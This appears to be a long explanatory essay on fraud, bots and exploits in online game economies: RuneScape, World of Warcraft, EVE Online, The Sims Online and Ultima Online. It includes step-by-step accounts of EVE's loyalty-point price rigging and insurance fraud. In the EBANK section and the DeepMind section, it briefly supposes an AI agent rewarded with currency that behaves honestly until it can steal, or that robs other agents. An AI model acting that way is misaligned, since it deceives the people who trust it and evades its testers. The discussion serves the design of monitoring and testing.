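Jagex still bans millions of accounts a year. Jagex's *Bots* (2024) put the previous year's total at more than 6.9 million, and the rate in Old School RuneScape in early 2024 at 67,000 a week. Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) gives the most recent annual figures, which are 4.29 million bans in Old School and 135,000 in the main game. The pace has since risen sharply. Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) reported more than 6.2 million bans for 2026 by 2 June, or about 280,000 a week.

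None of these totals shows how many bots are running, because a higher total can mean either faster detection or more bots. Suppose farmers keep 10,000 bots going all year and replace each account as soon as Jagex bans it. If an account lasts 50 hours, each bot uses up about 175 accounts a year, and Jagex issues about 1.75 million bans. If Jagex catches bots twice as fast, so that accounts last 25 hours, it issues 3.5 million bans against the same number of bots. It would also issue 3.5 million if its detection stayed the same and the number of bots doubled.

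The amount of gold recovered is a better guide to how much a farmer loses when an account is banned. Jagex removed 26.8 trillion gold from Old School RuneScape in 2025, an average of 6.2 million per banned account, worth about £1.30 at the illicit price in the court case. Some accounts must have held far more than the average, so a typical bot probably held even less. The farmer's main loss is the time the account would have kept farming.

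Prices are a better guide to the number of bots. When bots disappear, the goods they used to gather become scarcer and more expensive. Notebookcheck reports that heavily botted items in Old School rose in price by 40 to 90 percent in 2026, and that hunting grounds once full of bots were empty. A player who has investigated bots for years said he had found no bots at one of these grounds for the first time in 20 years. Together with the faster bans, this suggests that Jagex reduced botting, even though simple bots remained in the free areas and some farmers were reportedly holding accounts in reserve. Players who gather these goods by hand now earn more because buyers pay higher prices.

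Jagex also says that its false positive rate is below 1 percent, but does not say whether that is a share of all bans or of the 89,000 appeals it had processed since September. Up to 44,000 innocent accounts could have been affected in 2025 if it means all bans, and fewer than 900 if it means appeals. Most of the bans it reverses were on accounts that someone had hijacked and used to cheat.

### Buying gold from the company

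Another approach is to give players a legal way to buy gold. In 2013 Jagex introduced bonds, which originally cost £3. A player buys a bond from Jagex with real money and sells it to another player for gold, and the second player exchanges it for 14 days of membership. The trade creates no new gold. It moves existing gold to a player who would rather spend money than time, and Jagex keeps the money. World of Warcraft has a similar system, the WoW Token, which players can buy with gold and exchange for game time or credit with Blizzard, but neither system lets a farmer turn gold into cash.

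Soon after launching bonds, Jagex said they had cut the wealth generated by gold farming by more than 80 percent, according to MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system*. This is the only direct estimate of the effect, and it comes from the company that sells the bonds. It also covers only the first weeks or months, before farmers had much time to cut their prices.

The illegal market survived. By the time of the court case, a £6 bond bought about 13 million gold, so the illegal price of £2.70 was less than half the official one. KPMG's *EU* (2026) describes a Lithuanian company that resold RuneScape gold and received a VAT bill of €46,688 for 2021 and the following years. In 2025 Jagex banned 139,000 Old School accounts for real-money trading.

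A buyer who chooses the illicit seller saves £3.30 but risks losing their account. If the account is worth £200 to them, a 1.65 percent chance of losing it cancels the saving. Official sales therefore work best alongside real penalties for buyers, which also deter people willing to pay slightly more than the illicit price but less than the official one. Jagex's *Bots and Real-World Trading Update* describes permanent bans for people who had spent years building up their accounts, many of whom had expected to get away with it. Jagex changed its penalties again in September 2025 to deter buyers.

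Bonds can also weaken a rule that requires accounts to pay for membership. In the worked example, a £6 membership turned a £5 profit into a £1 loss. If the farmer can pay with a bond bought for 13 million farmed gold, they give up only £1.95 in sales and still make £3.05. Blizzard has restricted this route for its Token. esports.gg's *Econ grinders, beware* reports that players can't buy Tokens with gold until they have paid real money for at least 30 days of game time and used it. The article criticises the rule because it also affects honest players who had covered their subscriptions with gold they earned themselves.

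Blizzard long refused to add the Token to World of Warcraft Classic, its recreation of early versions of the game. Gold was scarce in those versions, and saving up for a first mount was a large part of playing. *Thoughts on WoW Token in Wrath Classic* explains that Blizzard changed its mind for a later expansion because ordinary play there earns enough gold to cover a player's needs, and few people would feel they had to buy any. The company called the fight against gold sellers "an unwinnable war" and described the Token as one tool for reducing their profits. It had closed 73,057 World of Warcraft accounts in the previous two weeks.

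Many players who replied saw the Token as a way for Blizzard to make money. One complained that it put a dollar value on every activity in the game. They had a point about the incentives, because a company that sells gold, even indirectly, earns more when players want more of it and may be slower to fix a game where players feel poor.

### Casino bots in World of Warcraft Classic

In June 2026, a wave of bots in World of Warcraft Classic offered players gambling games instead of gathering anything. They stood in the capital cities, messaged passing players and filled the trade channel with advertisements. Players lost large amounts of gold in these games, according to PC Games' *Kampf gegen Casino-Bots* (2026). PC Games suspects that the bots earn much more this way than they would by killing monsters.

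The casino bots collected gold that other players had already earned, so the total in the game stayed the same. A record of the gold created and removed by the game would not have revealed them, and smaller gold rewards for killing monsters would have affected them only indirectly. Tracking transfers between accounts would have worked better, since a casino takes in gold from many strangers and pays most of them back less than they staked.

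Players fought the bots themselves. Warlocks summoned demons to attack them. Other players went to a swamp to pick up a harmful spell that spreads to anyone nearby, teleported back to the city and stood there until the bots beside them died. The bots' owners responded by buying character boosts, a paid service that raises a character's level, according to PC Games. Higher-level characters are presumably harder to kill. The campaign therefore raised the cost of each account, as a membership fee would, without any change to the rules. But the bots stayed, and the spell presumably also harms honest players nearby.

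Tom Ellis, a senior producer at Blizzard, said the company was working on a fix and that, if it went to plan, players would not notice the change. On 16 June, GameStar's *WoW wird aktuell von Casino-Bots heimgesucht, jetzt beschwört die Community Dämonen* (2026) reported that Blizzard was still working on the fix and players were still hunting the bots.

### The Temporary Economy Hold

Blizzard took a stricter approach to gold buying in World of Warcraft: Forever. At a question session in September, the designer Josh Greenfield admitted that the company had previously let gold buyers avoid serious consequences too easily. *Blizzard ostrzega graczy WoW* (Berlik, 2026) reports that Greenfield warned buyers they could lose accounts with up to 22 years of history. Blizzard also banned the popular practice of auctioning a group's loot among its members for gold, because it encourages people to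 buy gold.

Players bought gold even in the beta, although Blizzard was going to delete everyone's progress before the full release. By 2 October the company had acted against bots and buyers. One streamer lost gold worth $200, and GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard warns WoW Forever players* mentions others who insisted they had not knowingly done anything wrong. A player can receive farmed gold without knowing it, for instance by selling an item to someone who bought the gold from a farmer.

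On 14 October Blizzard announced the Temporary Economy Hold, which stops accounts it suspects of selling or receiving illicit gold from trading, sending mail, or using the Auction House or guild banks (shared stores for a group of players). GamesRadar+ reports that the purpose is to stop the gold before it circulates and give staff time to investigate. The measure addresses the problem Blizzard would face in November with the Blackmaw Hold farmers, some of whom may have spent their gold before Blizzard acted.

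Blizzard warned that there might be false positives while it adjusted the system. Even an accurate detector can produce many when offenders are rare. If 10,000 of a game's million accounts deal in illicit gold, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will freeze 9,500 guilty accounts and 9,900 innocent ones.

If the company banned all of these accounts automatically, 9,900 honest people would lose their characters. A short hold on trading harms them much less, because they can still explore, fight and finish quests. It hurts a farmer almost as much as a ban does, since an account that cannot hand over its gold earns nothing. This difference shrinks as the hold gets longer, because honest players are harmed more, especially those who spend most of their time making and selling goods.

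Bots were already bothering players of the full game by 24 November, according to GRYOnline.pl's *WoW Forever już zaczyna mieć problem z botami*. This doesn't show that the hold has failed, because the hold is meant to stop bots from delivering gold, not from gathering it. The price of illicit gold wouldn't show whether the hold works either. If the hold stops deliveries, gold should become scarcer and more expensive, but tougher penalties for buyers should make it cheaper. Blizzard introduced both measures within a few weeks, so a steady price could mean that neither works or that both do. Telling these apart would require knowing how much gold sellers deliver.

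## EVE Online: rigged rewards, fraud and public statistics

Outsiders have much better figures for EVE Online, whose maker has published detailed economic reports since 2007. EVE is a spaceship game that opened in 2003, and all its players share one universe. They build nearly all of its ships and equipment and sell them to one another for ISK, the game's currency. The rules let players lie to and steal from each other. The game's maker was called CCP Games until May 2026 and is now Fenris Creations.

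### Loyalty points for worthless cargo

In factional warfare, players enlist on one side of a war between the game's empires. They earned loyalty points for completing missions and exchanged the points for goods in their side's store. To encourage more fighting between players, CCP Games began in 2012 to award points for destroying enemy ships and their cargo as well. The company's *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains that the number of points depended on the value of the destroyed goods, which CCP estimated from a rolling average of recent prices.

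The designers included a safety margin by paying one point, which they assumed was worth about 1,000 ISK, for every 10,000 ISK destroyed. Anyone who blew up their own goods should therefore have lost nine tenths of the value. A group from the player alliance Goonswarm read the formula in a developer's blog before the release and decided that the margin was too small. One member described what they did next in a forum post, *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (Aryth, 2012).

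The group could turn its points into goods that sold for about 2,000 ISK per point. At that rate, destroying an item made a profit whenever CCP estimated its price at more than five times its real cost.

They began with datacores, which players use in research. CCP valued one at 317,000 ISK, but the group could get it from the store for 25 points and 25,000 ISK, or about 75,000 ISK in all. The estimate was only about four times the cost, which was not enough, but a bug made up the difference. The game awarded points for cargo that survived an explosion as well as for cargo that didn't, so the group collected the surviving datacores and blew them up again, earning points for each one twice on average.

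| For each datacore | With the bug | After CCP fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Points received | 63.5 | 31.75 |
| Points spent | 25 | 25 |
| Points left over | 38.5 | 6.75 |
| What those points sold for | 77,000 ISK | 13,500 ISK |
| ISK spent | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Result | 52,000 ISK profit | 11,500 ISK loss |

Aryth puts the group's overall cost at 1,390 ISK per point, which implies a smaller profit than this but still a good one.

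The group also manipulated the store's prices. A side doing well in the war got a discount, and players could improve their side's position by donating points. The group donated enough to halve the prices. At full price, they would have lost 23,000 ISK on each datacore, even with the bug.

Once CCP had fixed the bug, the group needed a larger gap between the estimated price and the real one, so they set out to raise the estimate. They guessed that CCP used a 90-day average across the whole game. To test this, they took an item that sold only five to ten times in 90 days, traded it among themselves for billions of ISK and waited. CCP's estimate rose to a record high. The full scheme then had five steps:

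1. Choose an item from the store that almost nobody wants.
2. Trade it within the group at an enormous price, in a part of space where nobody else will notice. The money stays in the group.
3. Wait for CCP to update its estimate.
4. Get many more copies at the real, low cost, load them into a cheap cargo ship, and destroy it with an alternate account enlisted on the other side.
5. Exchange the points for valuable goods and sell them.

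Kotaku Australia quotes a simplified example in which a player buys one of their own worthless items for a billion ISK, raising its average price from almost nothing to about half a billion. At that price, each copy destroyed would earn 50,000 points, worth 100 million ISK. The group's actual cost fell to 81 ISK per point, so points that sold for 2,000 ISK brought in almost 25 times their cost.

The players reported the problem themselves after about two weeks. On 21 June, CCP Navigator (2012) announced in *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points* that the company had corrected some prices and begun an investigation. Engadget's *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* (2012) valued the proceeds at $175,000. The players put them at 5 trillion ISK, a figure the company told Prima Games it had not verified.

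EVE allows market manipulation, but CCP called this scheme an exploit because it let players create points without limit. CCP took away the five players' gains and returned the ISK they had invested. It let them keep their accounts because they had come forward, and gave the one who filed the report its usual reward for informers.

CCP complained that the players should have reported the problem before using it, but its decision gave the next group little reason to do so. Players who exploit a fault for two weeks and then report it get their money back and may also get a reward, so at worst they lose time. A fine for late reporting would have made early reporting the better choice.

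The reversal also did little for other players. The group had sold thousands of implants, which improve a character's abilities, and prices collapsed for players who had earned their implants through missions. Its donations had overturned the results of hours of fighting, and players on the winning side congratulated each other on victories that came from those donations.

### Ships built to be destroyed

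EVE players could profit by insuring ships and destroying them, without rigging any prices. CCP offers insurance so that players can afford to risk their ships in battle. According to Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2010), full cover cost 30 percent of a ship's listed value and paid out 100 percent if the ship was lost. For a ship listed at 100 million ISK, the player therefore received 70 million after subtracting the cost of the policy. A player would lose 30 million if the ship had cost 100 million to build, but could make 5 million by self-destructing one that had cost 65 million.

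CCP had set the listed values in 2003 and did not change them for seven years. In June 2009 it made tritanium, a mineral used in shipbuilding, much more plentiful, and by October the price had fallen by a third. Some battleships now cost less to build than their insurance paid out. According to CCP Games' *Quarterly Economic Newsletter* (2010), players had been self-destructing about 1,400 ships a day, some because it was quicker than finding a buyer, and by early 2010 they were self-destructing more than 2,500. One character self-destructed 7,453 ships in under six months. A player quoted in Svarthol's *Low Mineral Values Fuel Insurance Fraud* (2010) estimated that destroying one ship every two minutes earned 150 million ISK an hour, or 5 million per ship.

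CCP punished nobody for this and described it as good economic sense. Whenever minerals became cheap enough, players bought them to build ships for destruction, which kept mineral prices from falling further and supported miners' incomes. But it also meant common ships cost almost nothing to lose, so battles carried less risk than the designers wanted.

On 26 May 2010 CCP Games tied insurance payouts to the current price of a ship's materials. It had said in *The Circle of Life* that it would use a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest figures. Payouts on battleships fell by about 35 percent. In early June, the number of ships that players self-destructed rose to more than 3,000 a day, probably because they expected further cuts and were cashing in their stocks, and then returned to about 1,400. Total insurance payouts in June dropped by 70.6 percent.

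A month before the change, Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2010) predicted that it would lower the minimum price of minerals but not remove it. If a ship's materials cost 100 million ISK when CCP sets the payout, self-destruction becomes profitable once they fall below 70 million. If CCP then recalculates the payout from a cost of 70 million, the new threshold is 49 million. Prices can keep falling like this as long as miners produce more than shipbuilders need. In July, Engadget reported that prices had dropped to the new minimum. CCP's figures to the end of June do not show such a drop. Common ships had become only about 5 percent cheaper, and self-destruction was back to its old level. CCP had also cut the supply of minerals from other sources, which should have slowed any fall.

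Players had long worried that linking insurance to the market would invite manipulation. Two years later, the loyalty-point scheme showed that rewards tied to market prices could indeed be manipulated. Fixed values avoid this problem but go out of date, and some market values are much easier to rig than others. The insurance formula was harder to rig because it relied on minerals that players traded in huge quantities and ignored extreme prices. The loyalty-point formula accepted a price for anything that fitted in a cargo hold, including items that sold only a few times in three months.

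### The theft from EBANK

EBANK was a bank that players set up and ran inside EVE. It took deposits, paid interest and made loans, and by June 2009 it held 2.3 trillion ISK of other players' money. Its directors had spent about two years building its reputation. The bank had a board and divided its reserves among several directors so that nobody could take everything. The chief executive, a well-known player called Ricdic, was also the lead teller, and customers sent most of their deposits to a character he controlled.

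That June, Ricdic took about 200 billion ISK, or 8.6 percent of deposits, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's largest player-run bank rocked by embezzlement* (2009). He sold it to other players for 6,300 Australian dollars. Another director, LaVista Vista, said in Engadget's *New perspective on EVE Online's latest bank embezzlement* (2009) that colleagues became suspicious when they saw odd transactions in Ricdic's account records. When they phoned him, he confirmed the theft. Customers then withdrew about 600 billion ISK, three times the amount stolen.

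LaVista Vista insisted that the bank was sound and that its checks had worked, but in August the directors froze all withdrawals. *EBANK Releases Financial Statements Revealing Depth of Crisis* (Svarthol, 2009) reported that EBANK had assets of 884 billion ISK and owed more than 1.9 trillion. The directors now put the theft at 250 billion, and the bank had lost another 275 billion on a loan that Ricdic had arranged. Dividing the reserves had limited how much he could steal, but it hadn't stopped him from arranging a bad loan.

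CCP banned Ricdic only for selling ISK for real money. WCNews' *Eve Online Hit By Embezzlement Scandal* points out that he could have stayed in the game if he had merely stolen the ISK. The company enforced the rule that protected its own business and left depositors to bear their losses. There is a case for this policy, because a reputation for honesty in EVE is valuable only if players are free to be dishonest. But it also means that players can lose years of savings and the company will not act on their complaints.

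Ricdic's theft differs from the loyalty-point and insurance cases because nothing in the game malfunctioned. Like the casino bots in World of Warcraft Classic, Ricdic only moved currency that already existed, and CCP could not have prevented the theft by correcting a price.

An AI agent rewarded for accumulating ISK would need a separate rule against fraud, because the game permits it. Testers would have to watch the agent until it controlled enough ISK to be worth stealing, because until then a banker who plans to steal behaves just like an honest one. EBANK's accounts list 75 billion ISK in salaries, less than a third of what Ricdic took for himself.

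### Operation Unholy Rage

Later that month, CCP began a campaign against bots and gold farmers called Unholy Rage. It had decided beforehand what to measure, and had banned about 3,000 accounts in March as a trial. *Unholy Rage* (GM Grimmi, 2009) reports that CCP banned a little over 6,200 paying accounts on 22 June, about 2 percent of those active. *Happy Rage Against Bots Day* (The Nosy Gamer, 2012), a post on a long-running blog about EVE, later added figures for the number of people online.

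| Measure | Change after the bans |
|---|---|
| Processor use per player | Down 30 percent |
| Average number of accounts online | 31,707 to 27,333, down 13.8 percent |
| Price of one common implant | Up nearly 100 percent |
| Market trade per day | Down about 10 percent |

The Nosy Gamer concludes that almost one in seven accounts online had been a bot. If the whole drop in accounts online came from the banned accounts, they must have been online about 70 percent of the time, which is believable for software that plays all day. Some of the drop may also have come from honest players who were away in late June.

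The implant price gives stronger evidence. It rose when CCP banned the bots, but some of the bans were temporary, for research, and CCP let them run out by oversight. The owners returned and sold the implants they had stored, and the price fell again. CCP then banned them permanently. Both price changes are hard to explain by anything other than the bots.

Miners benefited because asteroids that bots used to strip were now growing large, but implant buyers paid up to twice as much. CCP told The Escapist that it had found fewer than a dozen mistaken bans so far, which would be under 0.2 percent of all bans, although that counts only people who asked for a review.

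The bots came back. CCP issued more than 30,000 bans over the whole operation, many to repeat offenders. In December 2010, CCP Games' *Raging on* reported that the company was still banning hundreds of accounts a week. CCP also promoted PLEX, its equivalent of RuneScape's bonds, to reduce demand for illicit ISK. One developer later said in PCGamesN's *The war behind the scenes of Eve* that no game had ever got rid of bots completely.

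### Did published statistics expose the exploits?

CCP employed an economist, Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, whose team published prices, production and the flow of ISK every quarter and invited players to comment. The company still publishes economic reports, now monthly. CCP Games' *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) shows that mineral prices had fallen by about 52 percent in a year. Players can download the raw data and discuss it on the official forum.

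The hardest test of this system came in 2008. Players could build starbases in which reactors turned rare materials into more valuable ones. To save computing time, CCP's programmers had made the game skip any reactor with nothing connected to it, assuming it couldn't be running. But if a player started a reactor and then disconnected its supplies, the skipped reactor stayed marked as having just produced something, so every hour the starbase collected another batch of goods without using any materials.

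In December 2008 CCP found 232 reactors running this way. *War makes thieves and peace hangs them*, by CCP Pleognost, CCP Diagoras and colleagues, estimates that the owners made between 6 and 12 trillion ISK. The fault had probably existed since players first built starbases, and the owners had used it on an industrial scale for about a year while the economist was publishing his reports.

The totals were little help because the game was so large that the exploit, by the lower estimate, came to about 0.7 percent of a year's market trade. Figures for the affected goods were not much clearer, because demand was growing quickly and the extra supply looked like part of that growth. The company could see the exploiters' effect on prices only after it separated out their sales.

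Players had reported the fault three times, twice in 2005 and once in 2007, but staff treated each report as one customer's technical problem. CCP banned 134 accounts and promised to check individual items automatically for anomalies instead of relying on general trends.

The loyalty-point scheme came more than three years later, and CCP learned of it from the players who were using it. The graph CCP published afterwards shows an enormous jump in points earned, lasting about two weeks. An automatic alarm on the number of points earned would have been enough to detect it. CCP had promised to monitor market data, but loyalty points were a separate currency.

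Statistics were more useful for insurance, where CCP could count the ships that players destroyed and see whether its change had worked. Even so, CCP didn't make the change until seven months after self-destruction had become profitable.

Players sometimes analyse the economy themselves. One calculated that a single group of bots could earn ISK worth $13,750 a month by fighting computer-controlled pirates for ten hours a day, according to PC Gamer's *Bots are threatening EVE Online's economy and players are fed up*. In its *Monthly Economic Report* (2025), CCP Games announced plans to publish the price history of each type of item and the source of each price, which could help outsiders spot rigged estimates.

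Openness can help people exploit a system. Aryth's group planned its scheme from a formula that CCP had published. But CCP had not published how it averaged prices, and the group worked that out with a few experiments, so keeping the formula secret would probably have delayed the group without stopping it.

### A council to watch the company

Players also needed protection from the company's own staff. In February 2007 a developer confessed in *On Recent Allegations* (CCP t20, 2007) to unlawfully obtaining blueprints in the game the previous June. Blueprints let their owner manufacture goods, and the rare ones were very valuable. According to GameSkinny, the developer had been giving rare items to a powerful player alliance. The company had discovered the case in a routine check months before the confession. Its chief executive admitted in *The Commitment* (CCP Hellmar, 2007) that the company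 had not acted as decisively as in the past.

CCP responded by strengthening its internal investigations department and creating the Council of Stellar Management, which players elect to represent them. During the starbase investigation, the company showed its preliminary findings to the council and used the members' feedback. It also investigated the members and cleared them.

The council has raised economic problems too. In spring 2010 CCP was about to let players produce goods that had previously come from computer-controlled traders at fixed prices. Some players bought huge stocks first, including 2.6 trillion ISK of silicate glass in one day, when all the game's sinks together normally removed about 300 billion ISK a day. The council took this up with CCP, which promised to analyse it. The published figures and the council worked well together because players could see the hoarding and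 had someone to pursue it.

But the council's members are players with their own interests. LaVista Vista, for instance, had served on it before defending EBANK's finances to the press. The council also didn't prevent another collapse of trust in 2011, when players revolted over the company's plans for selling items, as PC Gamer's *How greedy microtransactions sparked EVE Online's disastrous Summer of Rage* describes. The council is better suited to questioning what the company does than to finding exploits, because finding them requires access to individual accounts.

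### Google DeepMind's offline copy

In May 2026 CCP became independent of its owner, Pearl Abyss, and took the name Fenris Creations. At the same time, Fenris Creations (2026) announced that Google had bought a minority stake and that Google DeepMind would use EVE Online for research. The researchers want to study agents that keep learning, remember what they learn and plan over weeks or months.

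Moufarek and Bolton describe three planned stages for the work. It starts with an offline copy of EVE Online, without live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a separate game in which players can program some of the structures they build, so an agent may have to adapt to new rules. The partners would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself, or into the shooting game EVE Vanguard, only if the agents' capabilities mature. An AI system based on Google's Gemini models already advises new EVE Online players, but it does not play.

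Fenris plans an open beta of Frontier followed by a full launch in 2027, according to *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (The Nosy Gamer, 2026). The company cut nine jobs from the Frontier team in early November and announced another 25 cuts in Reykjavík at the end of the month. Someone will still have to investigate exploits in Frontier, whether people or agents find them.

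An offline copy should be good at revealing faults that depend only on the game's rules. An agent could discover the reactor bug alone, with only a starbase and some time. It could also discover that self-destruction is profitable, if the researchers give minerals realistic prices. The first part of the loyalty-point scheme should also work in the copy, because a few accounts under one agent's control can rig the price of an item that nobody else trades. The copy would predict the profit less reliably, because that depends on how many people want to buy the goods and how far their price falls.

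The copy also needs a market that reacts to the agent's trades. *Intelligent Trading Agents for Massively Multi-player Game Economies*, by Reeder, Sukthankar and colleagues, used four weeks of recorded EVE prices to train and test an agent that bought and sold manufacturing materials. With the best choice of market information, the agent got better prices than every fixed strategy in the comparison. But the other traders in the recording could not respond to its orders, so an agent trained this way could never learn that its own purchases raise prices. A test on recorded data would therefore miss the central step of the loyalty-point scheme.

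Fraud is much harder to study without people. DeepMind could fill the copy with other agents and see whether one of them robs the rest, but this would show only that it is willing to steal, not whether human players would trust it with their savings for two years or notice the warning signs. The wider effects of bots also depend on people. An offline test can measure server load, but not how many miners give up when bots take all the asteroids, or how many buyers leave when prices double.

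Moufarek and Bolton suggest that agents like these could test games for faults during development. Fenris could check how well they do this by using faults from EVE's past. It could restore the 2009 insurance values, the 2012 loyalty-point formula and the reactor bug to the offline copy, then see which ones the agents find and whether its monitoring detects the exploitation. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on old regulations. The agents may have read about the EVE exploits, so the researchers would also need to plant new ones.

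## Ultima Online and The Sims Online: ratings used as threats

EBANK's customers had to rely on word of mouth to judge whether Ricdic was honest. The Sims Online, which the studio Maxis released in December 2002, displayed each player's reputation on screen. It was an online version of a best-selling dollhouse game, and its players built houses, invited one another round and tried to become popular. Players could declare one another trustworthy or untrustworthy. Each profile showed the player's face surrounded by the faces of people who had rated them, outlined in green for trust and red for distrust.

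Maxis had tried to stop players from harassing each other in The Sims Online. *Digital Dystopia* (Steen, Davies and colleagues, 2006) notes that the game had no public land where players could bother others. Owners could ban people from their houses, and a character trapped in a room could walk through whoever was blocking the door. The game also had no guns. With these restrictions in place, a red link was one of the few ways left to hurt another player.

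### The Sims Mafia

*Virtual Mafia in Online Worlds* (Schneier, 2009) quotes an essay by Randy Farmer, one of Habitat's designers, about a group in The Sims Online that called itself the Sims Mafia. The group approached newcomers and demanded all their simoleans, the game's currency. If a newcomer refused, every member would mark them as untrustworthy. Their profile would turn solid red, and nobody would play with them or rent them a house. Three members had already marked the newcomer to show that the threat was real, and they promised to turn the links green after payment. Farmer says a typical newcomer decided that the game wasn't worth $10 a month.

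The links suited extortion because they were free to give and required no previous dealings with the victim. The gang could also remove them, so it could charge victims for doing so. Newcomers made the best targets because three red links would be the only ones on their profiles, whereas the same three would hardly show among an established player's sixty green ones.

Farmer's dialogue is a reconstruction, but a summer 2003 article in the Lawrence Journal-World, *Getting anti-social with the Sims*, supports the main points. In it, Jeremy Chase, a co-founder of the group, admits to shaking down his enemies. The article also describes gangs using red links to stigmatise people, which could be devastating for someone who had spent hours building a reputation.

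According to Steen and colleagues, Chase's group and a rival gang both claimed to be punishing troublemakers whom the company ignored. Some of their victims may have deserved it, but other players could not tell which, because a red link given for bad behaviour looked the same as one given for refusing to pay.

Maxis said in June 2003 that its updates had made most of the mafias' behaviour impossible. Six months later, Chase boasted that he controlled the game's first city. Subscriptions fell from about 105,000 in June 2003 to 57,500 the following April, but the mafias were probably not the main reason. The two players Steen and colleagues followed lost interest because earning skills and money was slow and boring.

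### Why Farmer would hide negative scores

Farmer's rule is that a company should never publicly display negative trust scores for its active users. Futurismic quotes his reason, which he calls "karma bankruptcy". A new account starts at zero, so anyone whose score falls far enough below zero does better to abandon the account and open another. The worst offenders then disappear from the list that was meant to expose them. Farmer's example is eBay, the auction site, where most sellers with more than three red stars had sold nothing for months or years. They had either given up or moved to new accounts.

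Public negative scores have two separate problems. They do little to deter a guilty person who can throw the account away, and they enable extortion, because an innocent person who wants to keep their account may pay to avoid a bad score. Hiding negative scores helps with both, and the company can still collect complaints privately and investigate them.

People can also use positive ratings as threats if they can withdraw them. But only someone who has already given a green link can threaten to take it back, so a gang of strangers could not threaten a newcomer this way.

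### Ultima Online's murder counts

Ultima Online had a more violent problem because its players could kill one another. In *Rep systems*, Raph Koster, who helped design the game, recalls the company's attempts to mark the killers. He begins with a single "notoriety" score that covered behaviour towards both players and computer-controlled characters. Players could change how they appeared to others by repeating easy actions involving the computer-controlled characters. They also found ways to fake generosity towards other players. Eventually, aggression against players was the only behaviour that gave others much information about a player.

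The company later separated these things. According to Stratics' *Reputation FAQ*, a guide for players, the replacement scores for fame and karma affected only how computer-controlled characters reacted to a player, although other players could still look up the scores.

The company counted each player's murders and let the count fade after a long time online. Killers left their characters logged in for days, running simple scripts, until the count had cleared. The company also tried two-stage ratings, and then "fast" and "slow" counts whose workings Koster no longer remembers exactly. Finally, it counted how often a player switched between good and bad standing, and permanently penalised those who did so too often.

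Koster thinks all of these failed because they relied on negative marks, and a player could escape even a permanent one by starting a new identity.

One reader objected that a powerful character takes a long time to replace. Koster admitted he had passed over this too quickly, but replied that people who want to cause trouble don't necessarily invest in their characters. David Edery, whose article on rating systems had prompted the essay, suggested attaching ratings to the paying account instead. Koster answered that players had an average of 2.5 accounts each, although the median was one. Most people would therefore feel the penalty, but a minority with many accounts could avoid it.

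Koster also claimed there was a mathematical proof that negative rating systems always spiral into chaos. When a reader asked where to find it, Koster thought it was in the work of Toshio Yamagishi, a social psychologist who studied trust, but wasn't sure. The claim is probably too strong, since eBay displayed negative ratings for years and stayed in business, but there is a proof of a more modest claim.

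### The price of a free name

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, imagine a large community whose members meet in random pairs, again and again. Each member can see the past behaviour of the name they are dealing with, and chooses whether to be honest or to cheat. These are the points one member earns from a meeting:

| | The other person is honest | The other person cheats |
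|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | −1 |
| Cheats | 2 | 0 |

The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever the other person does, cheating earns one point more than honesty in that meeting.
2. If names are permanent, the next person can punish a cheater by cheating them in return. The cheater gains one point today but gets −1 instead of 1 tomorrow, so honesty pays.
3. If new names are free, the cheater comes back as a newcomer. Should people welcome newcomers, the cheater can earn 2 in every meeting while honest members earn 1.
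4. Nobody can tell a returning cheater from a real newcomer. To make cheating unprofitable, established members have to treat all newcomers worse than they treat one another.

Suppose established members always cheat newcomers, and newcomers put up with it. Someone who cheats once and returns under a new name earns 2 and then −1, a total of 1 over two meetings, when staying honest would have earned 2. If few people join or leave, established members need to cheat newcomers only about half the time. A newcomer then gets 0 on average, so changing names brings no advantage.

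Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues" and found versions of it in real markets. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

This arrangement hurts people who have done nothing wrong. If newcomers replace a tenth of the members after every round, the average score drops from 1 to about 0.95. If they replace a quarter, it drops to about 0.86. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes. An agreement that everyone will stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats would strongly deter cheating, but a single mistake, such as a mistyped key, would then end all cooperation.

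So the proof allows for ratings that work, because people will behave well to keep a good name if having no name is unpleasant enough. This fits an eBay experiment by Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002), in which an established seller earned 7.6 percent more than newcomer identities did for comparable goods. New identities with one or two negative ratings earned no less than new identities with none. This surprised the researchers, but it is what we'd expect if buyers already distrusted every newcomer.

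Established sellers had more to lose from negative ratings. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2005) found in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* that a seller's first negative rating changed weekly sales growth from 7 percent to -7 percent. Negative ratings can therefore restrain people whose accounts are valuable, an effect Koster understates when he describes Ultima Online.

An entry fee could replace the bad treatment of newcomers. But if a rich player cares a hundredth as much about a dollar as a poor player does, the fee has to be a hundred times larger to deter the rich player, and a fee that large will keep the poor player out.

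Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent name per community. An intermediary would check that the person had not already received one, then use encryption to certify the new name without seeing it. People could still join without a certified name, but others would have good reason to distrust them. This keeps a person's real identity private and prevents them from escaping the consequences of bad behaviour by starting again under a new name.

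### What happens to good ratings

A system with only positive ratings avoids red profiles, but Koster describes several ways it can go wrong. In one, the members of a guild all rate their leader highly every day. A guild of fifty would give its leader about 1,500 ratings a month, while a trader who deals fairly with three strangers a day would get at most 90. The software can't simply reject the guild's ratings as false, because the members really support their leader.

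Scores also drift upwards when ratings are easy to give. Once nearly everyone has five stars, people read four stars as a complaint, and the scale has only two useful values left. Koster suggested giving each player only five votes, which they could move around. This would keep votes scarce, but a player could still threaten to move one.

Rating inflation may get worse when the ratings are worth something. A commenter on Koster's essay had worked on a forum for a large European chain of pet shops, where good ratings earned points that members could spend or donate to animal shelters. Members accused people who rated them badly of stealing food from pets. The commenter said that helpful answers tended to score poorly, especially when they weren't what the person asking wanted to hear, and that people with many friends scored well even if they posted spam.

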